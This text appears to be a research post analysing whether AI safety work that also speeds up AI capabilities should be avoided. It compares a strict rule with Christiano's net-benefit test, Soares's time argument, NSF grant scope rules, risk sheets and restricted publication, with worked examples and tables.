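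Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves argue for starting early on the problems they recommend. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which estimated that about 75% of the decisions critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Their argument applies equally to methods of supervising AI, because a company that has already built its training process around an unreliable judge will find that judge expensive to replace.

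Fast progress also shortens the time in which an answer is useful. If a company releases a new frontier model every three months, and outside researchers need six months after each release to study it, their results will always describe a model two generations old. The US government settled the June dispute in about three weeks, so a team that began designing its tests on 12 June would have struggled to contribute. Researchers can wait for the model itself, but they need tests, tools and training methods ready when it arrives.

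Waiting therefore makes sense for research on model organisms and interpretability when today's models lack the trait researchers want to study, since the delay may be only a few months. For scalable oversight, waiting is a poor policy because developers won't wait for a reliable way to check AI work before relying on it, and the strict rule would prevent safety researchers from training the systems needed to find one.

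## Looser alternatives to the rule

Any rule that lets safety researchers train the systems they need for scalable oversight has to allow some gain in capabilities, so it also has to specify how much. In the 2023 discussion with Hendrycks, Christiano illustrated this tradeoff with two hypothetical projects. Project P adds 1 unit of safety and no capability, and Project Q adds 10 units of safety and 1 unit of capability. A unit of safety takes about as much labour to discover as a unit of capability. Christiano thought Q was better.

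### Choosing between the two projects

The strict rule rejects Q and allows P. Ranking projects by their ratio of safety gain to capability gain also favours P. Q's ratio is 10/1, while P's is 1/0, which we can treat as infinite by letting the capability gain shrink towards zero. This is an odd way to choose projects, because one that added 0.01 units of safety and no capability would also beat Q. The ratio also ignores a project's size, so one that adds 100 units of safety and 10 of capability scores the same as Q.

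Christiano preferred the net-benefit test:

net benefit = safety progress − *X* × acceleration

*X* is the number of units of safety needed to make up for one unit of acceleration. P scores 1 whatever *X* is, and Q scores 10 − *X*, so Q is better when *X* is below 9. Between 9 and 10, Q still does more good than harm, but P is better. Above 10, Q does more harm than good.

The strict rule is the case where *X* is infinite. For any finite *X*, a big enough safety gain outweighs a unit of capability. Even if *X* is 1,000, a project with 1,002 units of safety and 1 of capability scores 2 and beats P. Anyone who defends the strict rule purely by its results therefore claims that no amount of safety can make up for even the slightest acceleration.

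A ratio can also favour Q if it describes AI as a whole. Suppose past research has produced 100 units of safety and 1,000 of capability, a ratio of 0.100. P would raise the ratio to 0.101 (101/1,000) and Q to about 0.110 (110/1,001). For small projects, this version is the same as the net-benefit test with *X* equal to the existing ratio. It seems closer to what Hendrycks and Mazeika meant by improving the "balance" between safety and capabilities. Their more cautious advice, the minimal-externalities standard, favours P but allows exceptions.

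Project P passes the differential progress test, and so does Q if a unit of capability would normally bring less than 10 units of safety. The test doesn't rank the projects.

### Estimating the harm

Christiano estimated the size of the harm in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, a 2023 post from the AI safety company Conjecture. He used three numbers:

- *A* is the number of researchers working on existential safety as a share of all AI researchers. He guessed 1% or 10%, depending on how broadly one defines the work.
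- *B* is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities by accident, compared with what they would achieve by working on capabilities directly. He guessed 10%.
- *C* is the harm of speeding up capabilities by a month, divided by the benefit of speeding up safety research by a month. He guessed 10.

Suppose *A* is 10%. In a month, safety researchers make a month's progress on safety. If they had worked on capabilities instead, they would have added a tenth of a month's progress there. By accident they add a tenth of that, or about seven hours. Each hour of acceleration does 10 times as much harm as an hour of safety progress does good, so the harm is 10% of the value of the safety work. If *A* is 1%, the harm is 1% of that value.

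Christiano thought that many safety researchers would put *B* much higher, at about 1, or even 10 for "good alignment work". This changes the answer a great deal:

| Accidental effect on capabilities (*B*) | Harm if *A* = 1% | Harm if *A* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of direct work | 1% of the safety value | 10% |
| Equal to direct work | 10% | 100% |
| Ten times direct work | 100% | 1,000% |

He said that externalities become worth thinking about at *B* = 1 and a major consideration in choosing projects at *B* = 10. In the bottom row, the net effect of safety research is zero or negative.

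The same numbers give a value for *X*. Because the safety field is much smaller than the capabilities field, the same labour advances it further. If *A* is 10%, labour that advances safety by a month would advance capabilities by only a tenth of a month. *X* is therefore *A* × *C*, which is 0.1 if *A* is 1%, and 1 if *A* is 10%. Q then scores 9.9 or 9, far more than P. With *A* at 10%, *C* would have to reach 90 for P to match Q.

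Christiano thought that most further corrections would lower the estimate. The calculation assumes that only capabilities research brings powerful AI closer, but that safety research is just a tenth of everything that reduces the risk. He put capabilities research at less than 30% of the causes of acceleration, which also include more computing power, experience with products and the training of new workers. His own estimate of the harm was about 1% of the value of safety progress.

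He also argued that avoiding 30% of safety topics would reduce output by much more than 30%, and guessed that this was at least two to four times as bad as scaling everything down. His reason was diminishing returns. If every topic shrinks a little, researchers drop their least useful projects, but if a topic closes, they also lose its best ones.

That argument is only partly right. Suppose there are ten equally useful topics, and output in each grows with the square root of the effort. If every topic loses 30% of its researchers, total output falls by 16%. If three topics close and their researchers leave the field, it falls by 30%, but if those researchers move to the other seven topics, it falls by only 16%. The loss would exceed 30% only if the closed topics were better than average or the other topics depended on them. Such dependence is plausible, because an audit that finds a fault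 is worth less when nobody is studying how to train the fault away. Even a 16% loss is larger than the 10% harm that the rule would prevent on Christiano's higher figure.

Christiano reached a similar result more directly in the discussion with Hendrycks. He guessed that if safety researchers made up a tenth of the field and ignored externalities, they would speed up AI by less than 1%. He thought that even an extra 10% of researchers working on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because they would get in one another's way and because progress depends heavily on computing power. He concluded that avoiding all safety work that improves capabilities would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

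### What has changed since 2023

Researchers should now measure *A* in labour, including that of AI systems, rather than headcount. Because AI probably speeds up capabilities research more than safety research, safety's share of effective labour may have fallen even if its share of people has risen. A lower *A* makes externalities matter less.

*B* differs so much between projects that a single figure is misleading. The experiments on persona vectors found no sign of a general gain, while work to make models better researchers could have a *B* of 100% or more. If a team spends 80% of its effort on projects with a *B* of 5% and the rest on one project with a *B* of 100%, its average is 24%, and the one project accounts for over four-fifths of that. The team could remove most of its externality by dropping that project and keeping the others.

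*C* has probably risen. Christiano expected it to, because acceleration also leaves less time for the world's other preparations. Governments now do much more to prepare than they did in 2023. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* adds that time still matters when AI systems do most of the alignment research, because those systems need time too. If *C* is now 50 and *A* is still 10%, then *X* is 5, and Q beats P by 5 to 1. If *C* is 100, Q does no net good and P is better. *C* is therefore the number most likely to overturn Christiano's conclusion, and also the hardest to measure.

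The Conjecture post also raised the concern that a small advance now might compound into a large one later. Its graph made this look alarming, but Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, pointed out that the "slight increase" it showed was as large as all the progress expected in a third to a half of the time left. He asked for equations and numbers.

If AI's abilities grow exponentially, doubling every 12 months, a sudden gain of 1% brings every later milestone forward by about five days, whenever the gain comes. Compounding does not increase the time saved. Timing matters if the growth rate itself rises, so that each doubling takes half as long as the one before. A 1% gain then removes about 1% of the time remaining, which is 18 days if five years remain but less than four days if one year remains. AI that speeds up AI research makes this second pattern more plausible than it was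 in 2023. That is a reason to take early accelerations more seriously, but a 1% gain would still not be catastrophic.

### The case for a firm rule

Hendrycks agreed that the underlying goal was a better balance between safety and capabilities, but he didn't want researchers to choose projects by estimating their effect on that balance. He borrowed moral philosophy's distinction between a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act was right, and a decision procedure, which people follow to decide what to do. He treated the safety-capabilities ratio as the criterion and the minimal-externalities standard as the procedure. Similarly, the right speed for a car depends on the road, the weather and the driver, but a posted limit may prevent more crashes than leaving speed to each driver's judgement.

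One of his reasons was uncertainty, which can change the result of the net-benefit test. Suppose a researcher is 90% sure that *X* is 1 but sees a 10% chance that it is 100. The expected value of *X* is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9, so Q's expected score is −0.9. Under the test, the researcher should choose P, even though Q is very probably better.

Motivated reasoning is another problem, because capabilities work brings money, publications and prestige, which give researchers reasons to overestimate its safety benefit. If they overstate the safety gain of every project by a factor of *k* and understate the capability gain by the same factor, Q's true safety gain is 10/*k*, its true capability gain is *k*, and P's true safety gain is 1/*k*. Q is then the better choice only if 9/*k* is greater than *kX*. With *X* at 1, a threefold error in each direction is enough to cancel Q's advantage.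 Errors of that size are plausible, given that researchers in the field disagreed about whether RLHF had brought powerful AI forward by days or by months.

Competition makes the bias worse. A company keeps most of the profit from a more capable model, while everyone shares the risk of faster AI. A company can also speed up AI without anyone else's agreement, as the Conjecture post points out. If ten groups estimate *X* and only the most optimistic one goes ahead, AI still speeds up by as much as that group was willing to accept.

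Hendrycks also wanted a standard that would work for a much larger field, where thousands of new researchers couldn't discuss each case as a few who know one another can. An outsider can check a model's benchmark scores before and after a project, but can't easily check a researcher's private guess about *X*.

These are good reasons for caution, but they support the minimal-externalities standard much better than the strict rule. Even if *X* averages 10.9, a project with 100 units of safety and 1 of capability has a net benefit of 89.1. A reviewer worried about threefold errors could divide the promised safety gain by three, multiply the expected capability gain by three, and see whether the project still passed. Hendrycks expected researchers to miss his standard sometimes and wanted stronger incentives to meet it rather than a ban.

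Christiano replied that this looked like deontology (the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results) applied where most of the good arguments for it don't hold. He didn't list those arguments, but the usual ones for rules against lying or stealing are that these acts wrong a particular person and damage trust, and a project that brings AI forward by an hour does neither. Firm rules also guard against people's tendency to judge badly in their own favour, and that argument does apply here. Christiano's stronger point was that he had seen no reasonable rough calculation that supported so much concern about externalities.

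Shah doubted that the bias ran in only one direction. He thought that many alignment researchers feel uneasy about adding to a problem that could end humanity, and that their peers press them to avoid capabilities work. Such researchers may prefer P because nobody will criticise them for it. Shah also thought it "extremely weird" to reject an act for having any bad effect, however much good it did.

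Even a firm rule leaves room for bias. A researcher who can't argue about *X* can still choose which benchmark to report, and the two measures of calibration led to opposite conclusions about the same kind of work.

### Soares's argument from time

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a stronger reason for refusing such trades in a 2022 note on differential technological development. The note is the source of the example in which four alignment problems each need 25 years of sequential thought. Soares had occasionally heard researchers defend a project by saying it gave two units of alignment progress for one of capabilities. He thought most such projects did more harm than good, because they used up time to finish work that more people could have done in parallel.

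In his example, powerful AI is 26 years away. Losing one year does no harm, but losing two is fatal, whatever researchers gain in return. *X* is then zero for the first year lost and unlimited after that. This is the best argument for the strict rule that someone who cares only about results could give.

The example depends on a large acceleration. If safety researchers speed up AI by 1%, they shorten 26 years by about three months, and the example leaves room for that loss. Christiano also objected that Soares had given no real evidence that alignment needs sequential work while capabilities research can proceed in parallel. One commenter asked whether building powerful AI might also require long sequential stages. If it does, extra work on the parallel parts would hardly make powerful AI arrive sooner.

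Soares called the example a simplified version of his view and did not endorse the strict rule. He supported some theoretical research on how agents reason, even though it might advance capabilities, and wrote that he was not condemning all alignment research with this risk.

### Banning only direct work on capabilities

Soares later made a much narrower request, asking people to stop pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "by your own hands and for that direct purpose". He exempted people whose alignment work occasionally, and to their regret, advances capabilities as a side effect, though he thought some of them made the wrong trade-offs.

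This rule allows Q as long as capability isn't its purpose. On the same condition, it allows a project that adds 10 units of safety and 20 of capability, which fails the net-benefit test if *X* is above 0.5. The rule depends on intentions, and the commenter M. Y. Zuo objected that everyone reading the request would see themselves as a reluctant exception. That is too strong, since many people openly want faster AI, and another reader thought the request could still have a substantial effect. But the concern is fair for safety teams, because most of them can describe a capabilities project as preparation for safety work.

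Christiano thought that, to the extent safety-minded people had sped up AI, they had done so almost entirely through deliberate advances, especially OpenAI's training of GPT-3. He considered this a much bigger issue than accidental externalities from safety research. If he was right, a ban on deliberate capabilities work would prevent most of the harm while restricting little alignment research.

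Christiano suggested a similar limit on publicity. He thought critics should object when a company creates excitement to help itself, not when safety research makes a product more useful. Anthropic had trained a conversational model much like ChatGPT well before ChatGPT's release and used it for research without attracting attention. Under such a policy, OpenAI could have developed RLHF without publicly launching ChatGPT. He and Habryka estimated the effect of that launch in weeks.

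### The National Science Foundation's scope rule

The US National Science Foundation applied a looser rule in its call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which offered $20 million over two years in partnership with the grant-makers Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call excluded projects that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on ordinary tasks.

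The announcement *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research* presented this as an explicit exclusion of research with high capabilities externalities. A commenter disagreed, and the wording supports the commenter. The rule depends on how a project improves safety and sets no limit on how much capability it adds. It would exclude a project that made a medical model safer only by making it more accurate, but it could allow a tool for understanding models even if the tool helped engineers more than it helped safety researchers. Q would be in scope as long as most of its 10 units of safety did not come from its 1 unit of capability.

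This is a sensible way to exclude safetywashing, but it differs from the minimal-externalities standard and in places conflicts with it. The call also excluded research on securing AI systems against adversaries, which ruled out much of the robustness work that Hendrycks and Woodside thought researchers could do with few externalities. It welcomed interpretability research, including methods for improving performance by directly changing a model's internal logic, and such methods could well make models more capable.

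All proposals had to define safety precisely and support it with rigorous evidence. The University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory reported that 11 projects received $10.9 million in the first year. NSF describes one at Harvard on mathematically rigorous methods for deploying generative AI, and another on a system for autonomous learning. The largest grants were $1.5 million over up to four years, far too little to train a frontier model. The awards therefore show that a funder can use such a rule, but they are little evidence of how it would work for the hardest of the six programmes.

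### Risk sheets and outside review

The X-Risk Sheets proposed by Hendrycks and Mazeika let researchers choose between P and Q but require them to explain the choice. Besides the list of general capabilities, a sheet includes questions about how the work improves safety more than capabilities, whether general intelligence or education predicts the skill in question in people, and how the work might bring the risks closer. On a sheet about training anomaly detectors with varied examples of unusual data, the answer to the last question is that better detection might help models choose which data to learn from. The same answer mentions that the technique could help a totalitarian government stay in power, a danger that no capabilities test would reveal.

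A sheet takes little effort to fill in and records the information needed to apply the other rules. Its weakness is that researchers assess their own work and can decide, as with the Jiminy Cricket games, that an effect is too small to tick the box.

Outside review addresses that weakness. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, the 2026 essay that criticised training models in alignment-related skills, asks researchers on dual-use projects to have others attack their reasoning, in public unless the idea is dangerous to share. It also asks them to register in advance how they will handle dangerous findings. A team that already has an exciting result will find it harder to decide fairly whether to publish it.

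Reviewers could apply the net-benefit test without their careers depending on the answer, but they would still need a realistic alternative for comparison. A defender of the criticised work replied that almost any alignment project has some harmful side effect, so people can always ask why researchers didn't choose a project with different risks. Review also takes time. If a project gives safety researchers a six-month head start, a three-month review uses up half of it.

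### Restricting publication

Researchers can also carry out Q and limit who learns the results. Conjecture adopted a policy for information that might be dangerous to share, partly because of externalities from safety work. Suppose that sharing Q only with trusted groups cuts its capability effect from 1 unit to 0.2, and its safety benefit from 10 units to 6. The restricted version scores 6 − 0.2*X* and the public version scores 10 − *X*, so restriction is better when *X* is above 5.

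Soares pointed out that the risk depends on the kind of research. An unusual idea is unlikely to speed up AI, but it could have a large effect if it does, because nobody else may be close to finding it. A mainstream idea is more likely to speed up AI, but others would probably find it within months or years anyway. A 1% chance of bringing AI forward by a year and a 50% chance of bringing it forward by a week both average out to about three and a half days. Soares wanted researchers working on either kind of idea to be careful about what they published.

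Restricted access to results is hard to maintain, since even vague details can be enough for others to reproduce a technique. It also does little to limit capability gains when the research takes place inside a leading AI company, because the company can use the results in its next model. And it prevents outsiders from checking safety claims, even though enabling those checks was a main reason for publishing interpretability tools.

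### Asking whether others would do it anyway

Some researchers ignore externalities because they expect somebody else to make the same advance soon. *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, a proposal written when GPT-2 was the topical example, puts the likely delay at six months. Its author had given up several ambitious capabilities projects and always saw someone else do them soon afterwards. They mostly accepted the argument but worried that it was popular because it let researchers carry on as before. The proposal suggests that one to four people spend up to two years on a proper study and write guidelines.

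As with the conceptual reasoning work, this argument discounts Q's benefits along with its harm. Suppose that *X* is 1 and a six-month head start keeps a tenth of both. Q's score falls from 9 to 0.9, below P's score of 1 if nobody else would do P. Q remains the better project only if others would supply its capability gain but not its safety gain, which is what defenders of philosophy datasets claim about their work.

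### How the proposals treat the six programmes

Requiring risk sheets and outside review would exclude none of the programmes. These measures would matter most for debate training, concealed faults in model organisms, and attempts to improve models' research skills, where a project's effects are large or hard to predict. It is clearer which research the other proposals would allow.

| Programme | Ban on direct capabilities work | NSF's performance rule | Restricted publication | Would others do it anyway? |
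|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Allowed | Excluded if safety comes mainly from a more competent assistant | Little effect, since the basic methods are public | Yes for chatbots, less so for training on values |
| Scalable oversight | Allowed unless better reasoning is the aim | Allowed if it improves detection of bad work and not just accuracy | Publish tests of judges; hold back some training methods | Yes in mathematics and code, less clearly elsewhere |
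| Model organisms | Allowed | Allowed | Hold back recipes for faults that are hard to find | Mostly no |
| Frontier evaluations | Allowed | Allowed | Publish scores; keep some tasks private | Yes for ordinary performance, less so for dangerous behaviour |
| Interpretability | Allowed | Allowed | Publish detection tools; review insights into better designs | Partly |
| AI for alignment research | Excludes raising general ability; allows assistants | Excludes safety gains that come mainly from general ability | Share specialised data on request | Yes for general ability, less so for philosophy |

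The table has no column for the net-benefit test because the result depends on the project. With *X* at 1, the test allows debate training if the gain in reliable supervision is worth more than the few points of accuracy, and it rejects a scaffold that mainly makes a better commercial agent. Raising general ability so that models can take over alignment research does badly under almost every proposal. The one argument for considering it harmless is that companies would do the work anyway, in which case safety researchers would gain little by doing it themselves.
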